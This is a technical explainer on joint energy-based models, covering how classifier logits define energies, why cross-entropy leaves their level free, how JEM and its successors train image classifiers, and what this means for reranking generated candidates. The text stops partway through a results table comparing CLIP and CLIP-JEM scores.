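# Classifier Logits as Negative Energies: Joint Energy-based Models and the Ranking of Generated Text

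## How a classifier's logits define an energy

A joint energy-based model (JEM) is a neural-network classifier that also scores how probable its input is. A classifier takes an input, such as an image or a text, and computes a raw number called a logit for each class, then converts the logits into class probabilities. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed getting this score from the same logits by reading them as negative energies. An energy is a number that is low for probable things and high for improbable ones.

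The idea was first applied to images and later to text. A common way to improve a language model's output is reranking, which generates several candidate answers to a question, scores each one, and keeps the best. A classifier that separates correct answers from incorrect ones can do the scoring. Under the JEM interpretation, it provides three possible scores: the probability that the candidate is correct, the energy of the candidate together with the label "correct", and the energy of the candidate alone. These scores can rank the same two candidates in opposite orders.

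### Logits, softmax and energy

Write x for the input and f_k(x) for the logit of class k. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the list into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

p(k|x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

Suppose the classes are "correct" and "incorrect", and a candidate answer gets logits 3 and 1. The exponentials are about 20.1 and 2.7, so the probability of "correct" is 20.1/22.8, or 0.88. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log of the probability the classifier gives the true class, averaged over labelled examples. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (Ou, 2024) calls such a classifier discriminative because it models the class given the input. A generative model covers the joint distribution of input and class, including how common each input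 is.

An energy-based model starts from the other end. Take any function E that assigns a real number to every object x, and set

p(x) = exp(-E(x)) / Z

Here Z, the partition function, is the sum (for continuous x, the integral) of exp(-E(x)) over every possible x. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities total one. Computing Z would require integrating over every setting of every pixel for images, or summing over every string for text, so in practice nobody can do it. The terms "energy" and "partition function" come from statistical physics but have no physical meaning here. Cheng and Courville (2023) applied the JEM construction to particle collisions in *Versatile Energy-Based Probabilistic Models for High Energy Physics*, and warned readers not to confuse the model's energy with the energy of the particles.

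Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, gives a short derivation of why the softmax uses exponentials rather than some other way of making numbers positive. Given classes with energies a_1 to a_d, Cho looks for the probabilities p_i that best combine low expected energy with high entropy. These maximise -Σ a_i p_i plus the entropy -Σ p_i log p_i, with the p_i summing to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives log p_i = -a_i + constant, and normalising gives p_i = exp(-a_i) / Σ_j exp(-a_j), which is the softmax with logits -a_i. So every softmax classifier is an energy-based model of the class given the input, and its partition function is easy to compute because it has only one term per class.

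### From class scores to a density over inputs

Grathwohl and colleagues extended this from classes to inputs. The construction has three steps and leaves the network untouched.

First, use the logits to define a joint distribution over inputs and classes:

p(x,k) = exp(f_k(x)) / Z

The joint energy is therefore E(x,k) = -f_k(x). The normalizing constant Z now covers all classes and all inputs, so it is a single number for the whole model.

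Second, sum over the classes to get the probability of the input alone:

p(x) = Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) / Z

The marginal energy is E(x) = -log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)), the negative of the log-sum-exp of the logits. Log-sum-exp behaves like a soft maximum. It is never below the largest logit, and with K classes it exceeds it by at most log K.

Third, divide the joint probability by the marginal one. Z cancels, and what remains is exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)), the original softmax. The classifier predicts exactly what it predicted before. Taking logarithms of the same division gives an identity on which most of what follows rests:

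E(x,k) = E(x) - log p(k|x)

The joint energy of a candidate with the label "correct" is thus the candidate's marginal energy plus a penalty for doubt about the label.

This requires Z to be finite, which it is when the logits are bounded and pixel values lie in a fixed range. For text of unlimited length, Z is a sum over infinitely many strings, and it diverges if the logits stay above some fixed value on infinitely many of them. Capping the length makes the sum finite. If the logits are bounded above, so does multiplying exp(-E(x)) by a base distribution that already sums to one, such as a language model's probabilities.

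Parts of the construction are older than JEM. In *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006) described a multiclass classifier as a network with one penalty per class, where the label selects which penalty is the energy. This is the joint energy above with the opposite sign, but they normalised it only over the labels of a given input and did not define a density over inputs. Xie, Lu and colleagues (2016) defined such a density for each class in *A Theory of Generative ConvNet*. Their model, whose form they credit to earlier work by Jifeng Dai and colleagues, is p(x|k) = exp(f_k(x)) q(x) / Z_k, where q is a reference distribution, in their case Gaussian white noise. Each class has its own partition function Z_k, and the classifier's bias term for that class absorbs both Z_k and the class frequency. Grathwohl and colleagues dropped the reference distribution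 and used one Z for all classes, so the logits give class probabilities directly and a density over inputs up to a single unknown constant.

### Why the partition function drops out of a comparison

An unknown constant is no obstacle to ranking. The ratio of two inputs' probabilities under one model is

p(x_1) / p(x_2) = exp(E(x_2) - E(x_1))

and Z has gone, because it stood under both. The same holds for joint energies. Anyone choosing among eight sampled answers needs only the eight energies.

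The cancellation depends on both energies coming from the same model. LeCun and colleagues called energies "uncalibrated", meaning that their units are arbitrary, so the energy scales of two separately trained models need not match. Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that adding two energies multiplies the two distributions. This doesn't require the partition functions, although the relative weights must still be chosen. Mixing the distributions with given weights requires the difference between the two values of log Z. Z is also needed to judge whether a text is probable at all, as opposed to more probable than another text.

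For a prompt q and an answer x with energy E(q,x), normalising over answers gives p(x|q) = exp(-E(q,x)) / Z(q), where the partition function Z(q) depends on the prompt. When two answers are compared by the ratio of their probabilities, Z(q) cancels if they answer the same prompt but not if they answer different prompts. Normalising the same energy over all prompt-answer pairs gives a single Z, which cancels in both cases. Dai and Du emphasise that one energy function can represent either a joint or a conditional distribution, depending only on the normaliser.

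### Two candidates in opposite orders

Suppose a language model writes two answers, A and B, to one question, and a two-class classifier scores them. Its ("correct", "incorrect") logits are (3, 1) for A and (5, 4) for B. The last column shows A with 4 added to both logits.

| | A: (3, 1) | B: (5, 4) | A plus 4: (7, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "correct" | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Log-odds of "correct" | 2 | 1 | 2 |
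| Joint energy with "correct" | -3 | -5 | -7 |
| Marginal energy | -3.13 | -5.31 | -7.13 |

A ranks higher by label probability, but B ranks higher by both joint and marginal energy. The gap of 2.19 in marginal energy makes B about nine times as probable as A under the model's density over inputs. The identity from the derivation splits B's lead of 2 in joint energy into a gain of 2.19 from its marginal energy and a loss of 0.19 from its less certain label. This joint-energy ranking for "correct" therefore depends almost entirely on how probable the text is under the model.

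Adding 4 to both of A's logits multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax by the same factor, so the probability stays at 0.88. Both of A's energies fall by 4. *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (2026) writes out this identity for any number of classes. Both energies are now lower for A than for B. Two classifiers could therefore output the same probabilities for every input, and so have the same accuracy and loss, but assign the lowest energy to different inputs.

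This would be harmless if the logits carried real information about the density of texts. The joint energy would then rank candidates by p(x, correct), the probability that a text occurs and is correct. This is a valid quantity, but it favours common answers over unusual ones even when the unusual ones are more likely to be right. Ranking by p(correct|x) instead selects the answer most likely to be correct. This is equivalent to ranking by the log-odds, which for two logits is f_correct - f_incorrect, so any shift common to both logits cancels.

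### What cross-entropy training leaves open

The shift in the example can be different for each input, because adding any function c(x) to all the logits of x leaves the class probabilities unchanged. Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications*, call this the softmax's extra degree of freedom. A constant c only rescales Z and leaves the density the same, but a c that varies between inputs changes the density without changing the classifier.

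Such a shift does not change the cross-entropy loss. For a true class k the loss is -log p(k|x), which by the identity above equals E(x,k) - E(x), and adding c(x) to the logits lowers both energies by the same amount. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit j is p(j|x), minus 1 if j is the true class. For candidate A with the label "correct", that gives -0.12 for the first logit and +0.12 for the second. The two derivatives always sum to zero, so the training signal raises one logit and lowers the other by the same amount rather than shifting both together. Sustek and colleagues conclude that in standard classifier training p(x) "is not being optimized at all".

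LeCun and colleagues list ranking among the uses of an energy-based model, but they mean comparing two answers Y for one input X, and losses on energy differences train that comparison. In a correct/incorrect classifier, the candidate is the input and the label is the answer, so comparing the energies of candidates A and B means comparing two inputs. The classifier's loss compares only labels for the same input. A loss on pairs of candidates, such as the Bradley-Terry loss common in training reward models, would constrain the energy of A relative to that of B.

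It would be wrong to conclude that the level is pure noise. All inputs pass through the same weights, so training moves the level as a side effect, possibly in a systematic way. The marginal energy splits into two parts:

E(x) = -m(x) - log Σ_k exp(f_k(x) - m(x))

where m(x) is the average logit. The second part depends only on differences between logits, which training does constrain. The first is the free level. For A the average logit is 2 and the log-sum-exp of the centred logits is 1.13; for B the figures are 4.5 and 0.81. On the part that training controls, A has the lower energy. B's overall lead comes entirely from its average logit. Marín (2026), in *ZeroPoint*, makes the corresponding point about rejecting inputs whose marginal energy exceeds a threshold: if the method works, it works because of regularities that training happens to produce, with nothing in the loss to guarantee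 them. Fitting the level on purpose takes an extra training term for p(x), which is what JEM adds.

In language models, the level of the logits can have little to do with the data. These logits score the possible next tokens. Each is the product of the model's final hidden state and a vector for that token, called its output embedding. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) subtracted the average output embedding from every embedding after each optimisation step. This sets the average logit to zero without changing the probabilities, the loss or the gradients. Earlier work that they cite traces the shared drift of these embeddings to the second-moment term in Adam, a standard optimiser. If so, part of the level is an artefact of the training algorithm.

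Engineers care about the drift because computers round large numbers more coarsely. Stollenwerk and colleagues repeat an example with eleven logits, one at 128.5 and ten at 128. If rounding turns the 128.5 into 128, the first token's probability drops from 0.142 to 0.091. A popular remedy, z-loss, adds a small multiple (0.0001 in their experiments) of the squared log-sum-exp to the training loss. The squared log-sum-exp equals the squared marginal energy, so z-loss pulls the marginal energy of every context towards zero. This constrains the level, but it pulls common and rare contexts towards the same value, whereas a density model needs their values to differ.

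### A single logit has no free level

Many correct/incorrect classifiers output one number g(x) and pass it through a sigmoid to get p(correct|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(-g(x))). Solving for g gives g(x) = log( p(correct|x) / (1 - p(correct|x)) ), so the logit is the log-odds. Adding a constant to this logit therefore changes the probability. Candidate A would have g = 2, and adding 4 would raise its probability of being correct from 0.88 to 0.998, which would change the loss.

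A sigmoid classifier with logit g(x) for "correct" is equivalent to a two-class softmax with the "incorrect" logit fixed at zero. The joint energy of x and "correct" is then -g(x), and the marginal energy of x is -log(1 + exp(g(x))). Both decrease as g(x) increases, so ranking candidates from lowest to highest by either energy gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest by probability or log-odds. Using energy instead of probability therefore doesn't change the result of reranking.

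Pinning the "incorrect" logit at zero has a drawback if one still wants a density. It makes p(x, incorrect) equal to 1/Z for every x, so the model spreads incorrect answers evenly over all possible texts, including gibberish. Xie and colleagues also explicitly fix the score of one base category at zero, so images of that category follow the reference distribution, which is white noise.

How the logits are pinned also changes what the marginal energy measures. LeCun and colleagues write a two-class classifier with energies -G(x) and +G(x), which is logistic regression with log-odds 2G(x). The marginal energy becomes -log(exp(G) + exp(-G)), which is low whenever G is far from zero in either direction. A third candidate with log-odds of -6 is almost certainly wrong, yet its marginal energy under this symmetric convention is -3.00, lower than A's -1.13. With the "incorrect" logit pinned at zero,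 the values are -0.002 for the third candidate and -2.13 for A. The two conventions give identical class probabilities but rank these candidates in opposite orders by marginal energy. The joint energy with "correct" ranks A first under both.

Marín gives energies a meaningful zero by fixing the energy of one answer. ZeroPoint is a small model that picks one option from a list, such as the right queue for a support ticket, or declines to pick. The answer "none of these" always has energy zero, and every listed option has an energy of zero or below, so the energies can no longer all be shifted by the same amount. In one of Marín's examples, a request about an alarm comes with three unsuitable options. A softmax over the options alone gives each about 0.33, as it would if all three were equally good, while ZeroPoint gives "none of these" a probability of 1.00. In Marín's ablations, however,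 most of the benefit came from training on examples in which no option fits, and fixing the zero separated answerable from unanswerable requests only slightly better than an ordinary learned "reject" class.

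## Training an image classifier as a joint energy-based model

Classification loss leaves the overall level of a classifier's logits free, and JEM's extra training term ties that level to how probable the input is. Grathwohl and colleagues tried this on small photographs, and most later work has also used images. As recently as November 2026, *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* described JEMs as developed and evaluated "almost exclusively on images". Most of the evidence on what a trained energy can and cannot rank therefore comes from images.

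### Splitting the objective

JEM training maximises the log-probability of each training image x together with its label k, which splits into two terms:

log p(x,k) = log p(k|x) + log p(x)

Maximising the first term is the same as minimising cross-entropy. The second term rewards the network for giving training images a high density.

Grathwohl and colleagues split log p(x,k) into log p(x) + log p(k|x) instead of estimating its gradient directly. A direct estimate would require samples from the model, and it would be biased because the sampler stops after finitely many steps. The softmax gives p(k|x) exactly, so the classification term needs no samples. The split therefore keeps the bias out of that term, although both terms still train the same weights.

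Earlier energy-based models of images used a different split, log p(x|k) + log p(k), with a separate partition function for each class. Because these partition functions are unknown, the logits alone don't give class probabilities. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained their network on this objective, it reached 30.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, compared with 92.9% using the split above.

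### The likelihood gradient

Training needs only the gradient of the density term, and estimating it doesn't require computing the partition function. Write θ for the network's weights. Since p(x) = exp(-E(x))/Z,

log p(x) = -E(x) - log Z

Z is the integral of exp(-E(x')) over all images x'. Differentiating log Z brings down a factor of -∂E(x')/∂θ inside the integral and divides by Z, which turns exp(-E(x')) into the probability p(x'). The derivative of log Z is therefore minus the model's average of ∂E(x')/∂θ. Writing that average in angle brackets,

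∂ log p(x)/∂θ = ⟨∂E(x')/∂θ⟩ - ∂E(x)/∂θ

Following this gradient lowers the energy of the training image x and raises the energy of images drawn from the model.

Suppose only three images exist, each with energy 0 and so with probability 1/3. If every training example is the first image, the gradient with respect to the three energies is (-2/3, 1/3, 1/3), so a training step lowers the first energy and raises the other two. If half the examples are the first image and half are the second, the gradient for the first energy starts at 1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6 and reaches zero when the model's probability for that image is 1/2, its share of the data.

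The density term acts on the overall level of an input's logits, which cross-entropy leaves alone. The derivatives of cross-entropy with respect to those logits sum to zero, while the derivatives of the log-sum-exp are the class probabilities, which sum to one. A step on the density term therefore raises a real image's logits as a group and lowers those of a sampled image. The term also compares different inputs with each other, as a ranking does.

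### Langevin sampling

The gradient requires images drawn from the model. Grathwohl and colleagues obtained them with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts from some image and repeats the step

x_{i+1} = x_i - (α/2) ∂E(x_i)/∂x_i + ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with variance α. The gradient moves every pixel in the direction that lowers the energy, and the noise keeps the image from simply settling in the nearest dip. If α shrinks on a suitable schedule and the number of steps goes to infinity, the images follow the model's distribution.

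One iteration of JEM training runs as follows:

1. Draw a labelled image x from the training set (in practice, a batch of them). Scale its pixels to lie between -1 and 1 and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.03.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss for x and its label.
3. Choose a starting image for the sampler. With probability 0.95 it comes from a replay buffer, which stores 10,000 images from earlier iterations. With probability 0.05 it is fresh uniform noise.
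4. Take 20 Langevin steps with step size 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.01. Call the result x̂.
5. Compute the density loss, E(x) - E(x̂).
6. Add the two losses and update the weights, treating x̂ as a fixed image.
7. Put x̂ into the replay buffer.

The original pseudocode prints the density loss with the sign used for maximisation. The replication study *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation...* (Knopov, 2026) gives the opposite sign, which is needed for minimisation.

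The replay buffer reduces the computation per iteration by carrying chains over from one iteration to the next. Comparing data with samples from a short chain is called contrastive divergence, and the version that carries chains over is called persistent contrastive divergence. With a restart rate of 0.05, a chain lasts 20 iterations on average, or 400 Langevin steps, though each iteration runs only 20. When Grathwohl and colleagues started every chain from noise instead, they needed at least 80 steps per iteration for stable training. An odd side effect of the buffer was that samples from young chains almost always looked like frogs and those from old chains like cars.

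One Langevin step takes about as much computation as one iteration of ordinary classifier training. Training JEM with twenty steps therefore takes roughly twenty times as much, which is hard to reconcile with the statement in the paper's abstract that the approach "adds little overhead".

### Why the sampler is biased

A step size of 1 corresponds to α = 2 in the Langevin formula, which requires noise with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. Pixels range only from -1 to 1, so that much noise would obscure the image. Grathwohl and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.01, about 140 times smaller, kept the step size constant and stopped after 20 steps. They acknowledged that this procedure is no longer a valid sampler for the model's distribution.

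For small steps, this ratio of gradient to noise would be correct for sampling from a density proportional to exp(-20,000 E(x)) instead of exp(-E(x)). JEM's steps are not small, so the figure is only a rough guide. Still, the procedure is much closer to minimizing the energy than to sampling from the model's distribution. Yang and Ji (2021), in *JEM++*, analysed it as an approximate search for the image with the lowest energy. The trained energies therefore need not equal negative log-probabilities, even up to a constant.

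The density term also shapes the energy only at the training images and at images the sampler reaches, so nothing in the loss controls the energy of inputs far from both. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) notes that contrastive divergence learns from local perturbations around the data and does not explicitly train a model to create images from scratch. JEM's training is less local than classic contrastive divergence because some of its chains start from noise.

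### The 2019 results

Grathwohl and colleagues used a Wide-ResNet, a common image classifier of the time. The table gives their main CIFAR-10 comparison. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much the feature statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 38.4 |
| JEM trained on log p(x\|k) + log p(k) | 30.1% | 61.8 |
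| IGEBM, an earlier energy-based model | 49.1% | 37.9 |
| Glow, a flow model | 67.6% | 48.9 |
| Standard Wide-ResNet | 95.8% | none |
| SNGAN, a pure image generator | none | 25.5 |

JEM was the first of these hybrids to come close to the accuracy of an ordinary classifier. Grathwohl and colleagues had removed batch normalisation, a layer that rescales features using the statistics of the whole batch, and this alone lowered the plain classifier's accuracy from 95.8% to 93.6%. JEM scored 0.7 points below the lower figure, so comparing it with 95.8% overstates how much the density term reduces accuracy.

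When JEM's own samples were ranked by density p(x), the top 100 were all automobiles. Within each class, the highest-density samples showed a centred object on a white background, while low-density ones had colourful backgrounds such as forest. Ranking by label probability p(k|x) also favoured clearly centred objects. Keeping only the 10% of samples with the highest label probability raised the Inception Score, a measure of image quality, from 7.79 to 8.76. Selecting for high density did not reliably improve the quality scores.

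This is an early case of reranking with a JEM, and the label probability did better than the marginal energy. The test favored that outcome, because the Inception Score is higher for images that a second classifier labels with confidence. Grathwohl and colleagues also doubted the metrics. Still, the preference for cars and white backgrounds shows that a density gives high scores to common, simple pictures, which are not necessarily better.

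### Calibration and robustness

A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the baseline classifier reached 74.2% accuracy but was highly overconfident. JEM reached 72.2% and was nearly perfectly calibrated.

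The density term can also use images without labels. With only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the baseline reached 78.0% accuracy and JEM 74.9%. Adding the rest of the training set as unlabelled images improved JEM's calibration noticeably but did not improve its generalisation, which surprised Grathwohl and colleagues.

On 300 test images, JEM also resisted adversarial examples considerably better than the standard classifier did. These are images with small pixel changes chosen to make a classifier err. Running one or ten Langevin steps on the input before classifying it helped further, because the steps moved the image back towards a region of lower energy. At many attack strengths, JEM was still less robust than a classifier trained directly on such examples, a method called adversarial training.

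Later tests found JEM much less robust. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, as 4.28%. A standard classifier scored 0%, and the adversarially trained classifiers in the comparison scored between about 50% and 56%.

In another test, Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise and searched for images that a model labels "car" with more than 90% confidence. The search produced unstructured noise for the standard classifier and images with recognisable car features for JEM.

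### Detecting foreign images

If the marginal energy measures how probable an image is, it should distinguish images like the training data from other images. Grathwohl and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and tested several scores on other image sets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100, CelebA (faces) and random noise. The results are AUROC values, the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image scores as more familiar than a random image from the other set, where chance is 0.5.

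| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, density | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| JEM, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| JEM, highest label probability | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| JEM, density gradient | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Plain classifier, highest label probability | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Glow computes exact densities, yet about 95% of the time it assigned a higher density to an image of house numbers (SVHN) than to an image of the kind it was trained on. JEM's density ranked familiar images above unfamiliar ones more often than not. It did much worse than the plain classifier's confidence, which requires no density training, on SVHN and CIFAR-100, but better on faces.

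The density gradient score in the table measures how quickly log p(x) changes around an image, and an image with a steep slope around it counts as foreign. Grathwohl and colleagues reasoned that a point can have high density while its surroundings have very little, and that a real sample would almost never land at such a point. For JEM, this score performed better than the density itself on every foreign photograph set in the table.

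### Why training diverged

Grathwohl and colleagues reported unstable training as the main weakness of their method. Their models "regularly diverged throughout training", and they had to restart them with lower learning rates or more regularisation. They traced the problem to the replay buffer. Occasionally a stored image had a far higher energy than the rest, higher even than fresh noise, and its gradient was orders of magnitude larger than those of the other images. Clipping gradients, clipping energies and skipping unusual images all either failed to stabilise training or hurt the model. Lowering the learning rate and taking more Langevin steps helped but slowed learning. Late in training they raised the number of steps from 20 to 40.

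Knopov repeated the experiment in 2026, with 40 steps from the start. The better of two runs reached 92.88% accuracy, almost exactly the original figure, and an FID of 44.46. Both runs then collapsed, at epochs 116 and 122. Two more runs with a modified sampler, which replaced half the noisy steps with noiseless ones, collapsed at epochs 115 and 132. In the two runs with complete logs, the average energy of sampled images jumped from about -0.3 to more than 37 within one epoch, while that of the training images rose to at most 1.0. Test accuracy fell to between 12% and 24%. This is consistent with an outlier in the buffer, but Knopov had not kept the records needed to identify the image responsible.

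Knopov's second finding matters more for ranking. The AUROC for telling SVHN from CIFAR-10 swung widely during the stable part of training, as this excerpt from one run shows:

| Epoch | Accuracy | Mean energy, CIFAR-10 | Mean energy, SVHN | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 92.21% | -0.359 | -0.332 | 0.558 |
| 85 | 92.08% | -0.254 | -0.369 | 0.418 |
| 105 | 92.88% | -0.259 | -0.205 | 0.568 |
| 115 | 92.49% | +0.026 | -0.214 | 0.497 |

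Accuracy barely changed, but the dataset with the higher average energy switched three times. The second run, which differed only in its random seed, improved steadily from epoch 100 and ended at 0.608. Two seeds are few, but they show that the original 0.67, measured on a single run, is not a dependable property of the method. Even with a loss term that targets the level of the logits, that level can remain poorly determined when accuracy has nearly stopped changing.

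Running Langevin sampling on each test image before computing its energy made the results worse in all ten of Knopov's comparisons. At epoch 105, 20 sampling steps cut the AUROC from 0.568 to 0.500.

### Better samplers and flatter minima

Yang and Ji reported that the official JEM code regularly diverged before epoch 60. JEM++ limits how far each pixel can move in one sampler step, which prevents the extreme pixel values they saw when training collapsed. It also saves computation by reusing part of the gradient. The image feeds directly into only the network's first layer, so JEM++ computes the gradient through the remaining layers once and uses it for several quick updates.

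The third change is to the starting images, which JEM++ draws from Gaussian distributions fitted to the training images of each class. A new chain therefore begins as a blurry average of horses, for example. This made batch normalisation usable, which had failed when training mixed noise with photographs because their statistics are very different. Batch normalisation let Yang and Ji raise the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.1, though they also changed the optimiser.

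In its default setting, JEM++ reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and took 20.1 minutes per epoch, compared with 30.1 for JEM. A more thorough setting reached 94.1% but was slightly slower than JEM. Image quality hardly changed, with an FID of 37.1 in the default setting. After about epoch 100, further gains in either accuracy or image quality made the other worse.

Sustek and colleagues proposed another stabilised version, ST-JEM, whose training they say does not diverge. It also improved classification accuracy, but they traced the gain to the training procedure, not to the generative part of JEM. Better accuracy in a JEM variant is therefore weak evidence that learning p(x) helps classification. However, unlabelled data did improve ST-JEM's accuracy, which it had not done for the original JEM.

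Classifiers usually train on randomly shifted and cropped copies of each image, with padding at the edges. JEM also trained its density term on these copies, so it learned the distribution of cropped and padded images, and its samples showed the same artefacts. Yang, Su and Ji (2022), in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, kept the altered copies for classification but trained the density term on images without these alterations, which gave the largest gain in image quality.

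They combined this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each update, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes in the weights do little harm. An ablation on CIFAR-10 separates the two effects:

| Training | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
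| JEM++ | 93.5% | 37.1 |
| JEM++ with SAM | 94.1% | 36.6 |
| JEM++ without augmentation in the density term | 93.6% | 12.9 |
| Both changes (SADA-JEM) | 96.0% | 11.4 |

Nearly all the improvement in image quality came from the change to the data, while the accuracy gain needed both changes. SADA-JEM caught up with a standard classifier at 96.2% accuracy, though a standard classifier trained with SAM reached 97.2%. SADA-JEM's expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10 was 2.04%, compared with 4.2% for JEM and 5.5% for the standard classifier.

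SADA-JEM's density also detected foreign images far better than JEM's. With 20 Langevin steps, it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on SVHN and 0.92 on CIFAR-100, compared with JEM's 0.67 on both. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on altered copies had spread JEM's density too widely. A well-trained energy can therefore rank real photographs above foreign ones, and the weak results of 2019 came at least partly from the training recipe. These results call for some caution because an ordinary classifier's energy scores 0.91 on SVHN in the same comparison without density training, and Knopov's test of repeated seeds covered only the original JEM.

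Using more Langevin steps improved ranking but worsened generation. Going from 5 steps to 20 raised the SVHN score from 0.91 to 0.98 and accuracy from 95.5% to 96.1%, but worsened the FID from 9.41 to 13.1. The model also became much less robust to attacks. Yang and colleagues point to earlier work in which longer chains reached regions of very high model density and produced oversaturated pictures, so the images with the lowest energy were not the most realistic.

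The computation required for sampling still limits these models. Yang and colleagues write that good images require more sampling steps at 224-by-224 pixels than at 32-by-32, which keeps SADA-JEM from large benchmarks such as ImageNet. *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) also describes sampling as a bottleneck and rates JEM's images below those of dedicated generators, but notes that VERA, a 2021 successor, addressed the sampling problem. VERA trains a second network to supply the samples. It reached 93.2% accuracy and an FID of 30.5 in Yang and Ji's comparison.

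Another way to avoid the problem is to use different negative examples. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) keeps JEM's contrast between real and generated inputs but replaces the Langevin samples with counterfactuals, which are real examples altered until the classifier assigns them to another class. The search for a counterfactual can stop once the new class is probable enough, so it can be faster than Langevin sampling.

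### Adding adversarial examples

Jiang and colleagues used energies to explain why JEMs resist attacks less well than adversarially trained classifiers. For each test image, they measured the energy difference between the clean version and an attacked version. The average difference was 10.18 for a standard classifier, 5.93 for JEM, 2.66 for SADA-JEM and between 1.0 and 1.5 for two adversarially trained classifiers. Among these models, those with smaller differences were more accurate under attack. Adversarial training reduces the energy difference between clean and attacked images, while JEM training reduces the difference between clean and generated images.

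Their method, EB-JDAT, aims for both. It adds a third term to the JEM objective. For each training image, the algorithm takes five gradient steps to find a nearby image with high energy, then updates the weights to shrink the energy gap between the two. Jiang and colleagues compared the variants on CIFAR-10:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.90% | 4.28% | 38.40 |
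| JEM++ | 93.73% | 41.06% | 37.12 |
| SADA-JEM | 96.03% | 29.63% | 17.38 |
| EB-JDAT, built on SADA-JEM | 90.39% | 66.30% | 27.42 |

The gain in robustness is large, but accuracy is almost six points lower than SADA-JEM's and image quality is somewhat worse. Training took about 67 GPU-hours. Jiang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with a million extra generated images takes about 1,438 hours and reaches 63.35% accuracy under AutoAttack.

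In their ablation on the JEM++ version, training with only the robust classification loss gave an FID of 173.53 and collapsed at epoch 41. Adding the adversarial energy term lowered the FID to 42.57 and prevented the collapse. Adding JEM's original density term as well lowered the FID only to 39.67 and left robustness unchanged. Most of the ability to generate images therefore came from contrasting real images with nearby attacked ones, which requires no samples started from noise. For an energy meant to rank inputs, the choice of negative examples may matter more than how closely they follow the model's distribution.

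Knopov draws a related conclusion from the failure of the modified sampler. Small changes to Langevin sampling did not help, but a 2026 method by Yin and colleagues achieved an FID of about 9 on CIFAR-10 using the kind of bounded, noiseless search found in adversarial attacks.

### Scoring images against captions

The models so far have a fixed list of classes. Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, replaced the class with a caption. CLIP is a pretrained pair of networks that turn an image and a text into vectors, and the cosine similarity of the vectors measures how well the two match. CLIP-JEM takes the negative of this similarity as the joint energy:

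E(image, text) = -cos(image vector, text vector)

Cosine similarity lies between -1 and 1, so two energies can differ by at most 2. If these energies defined a probability distribution, no image-caption pair could be more than e² (about 7.4) times as probable as another. Probabilities in a realistic distribution over images vary far more than that, so the energy makes more sense as a ranking score than as a log-probability.

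The training suits ranking well because the loss directly compares the energies of different candidates for the same text. For each caption, it raises the similarity of the matching image and lowers that of the other images in the batch and of images the model has generated. A classifier trained only on labels doesn't make this comparison during training.

A replay buffer is useless here because captions almost never repeat. Ganz and Elad instead start from noise and change the pixels with AdamW, an optimiser with adaptive step sizes. They compute each gradient on a slightly noisy copy of the image. They also add an adversarial loss and train only the image network, leaving the text network unchanged.

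On captions from MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, the largest version of CLIP-JEM reached an FID of 23.4, compared with 9.1 for GigaGAN, the best generator in the paper's table. The comparison with CLIPAG, a version trained with the adversarial loss alone, is more informative. With the same mid-sized network and no image augmentation during generation, adding the energy loss lowered the FID from 82.0 for CLIPAG to 26.7 for CLIP-JEM.

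Ganz and Elad also tested CLIP-JEM by using it to score other systems' images, a use close to reranking. They scored three kinds of image against an editing instruction: edits by Imagic, a strong model, the unedited photographs, and pure noise. They then attacked the scores with tiny pixel changes meant to lower the good edits' scores and raise the others.

| Image | CLIP | CLIP, attacked | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM, attacked |
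|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagic edit | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Unedited photograph | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

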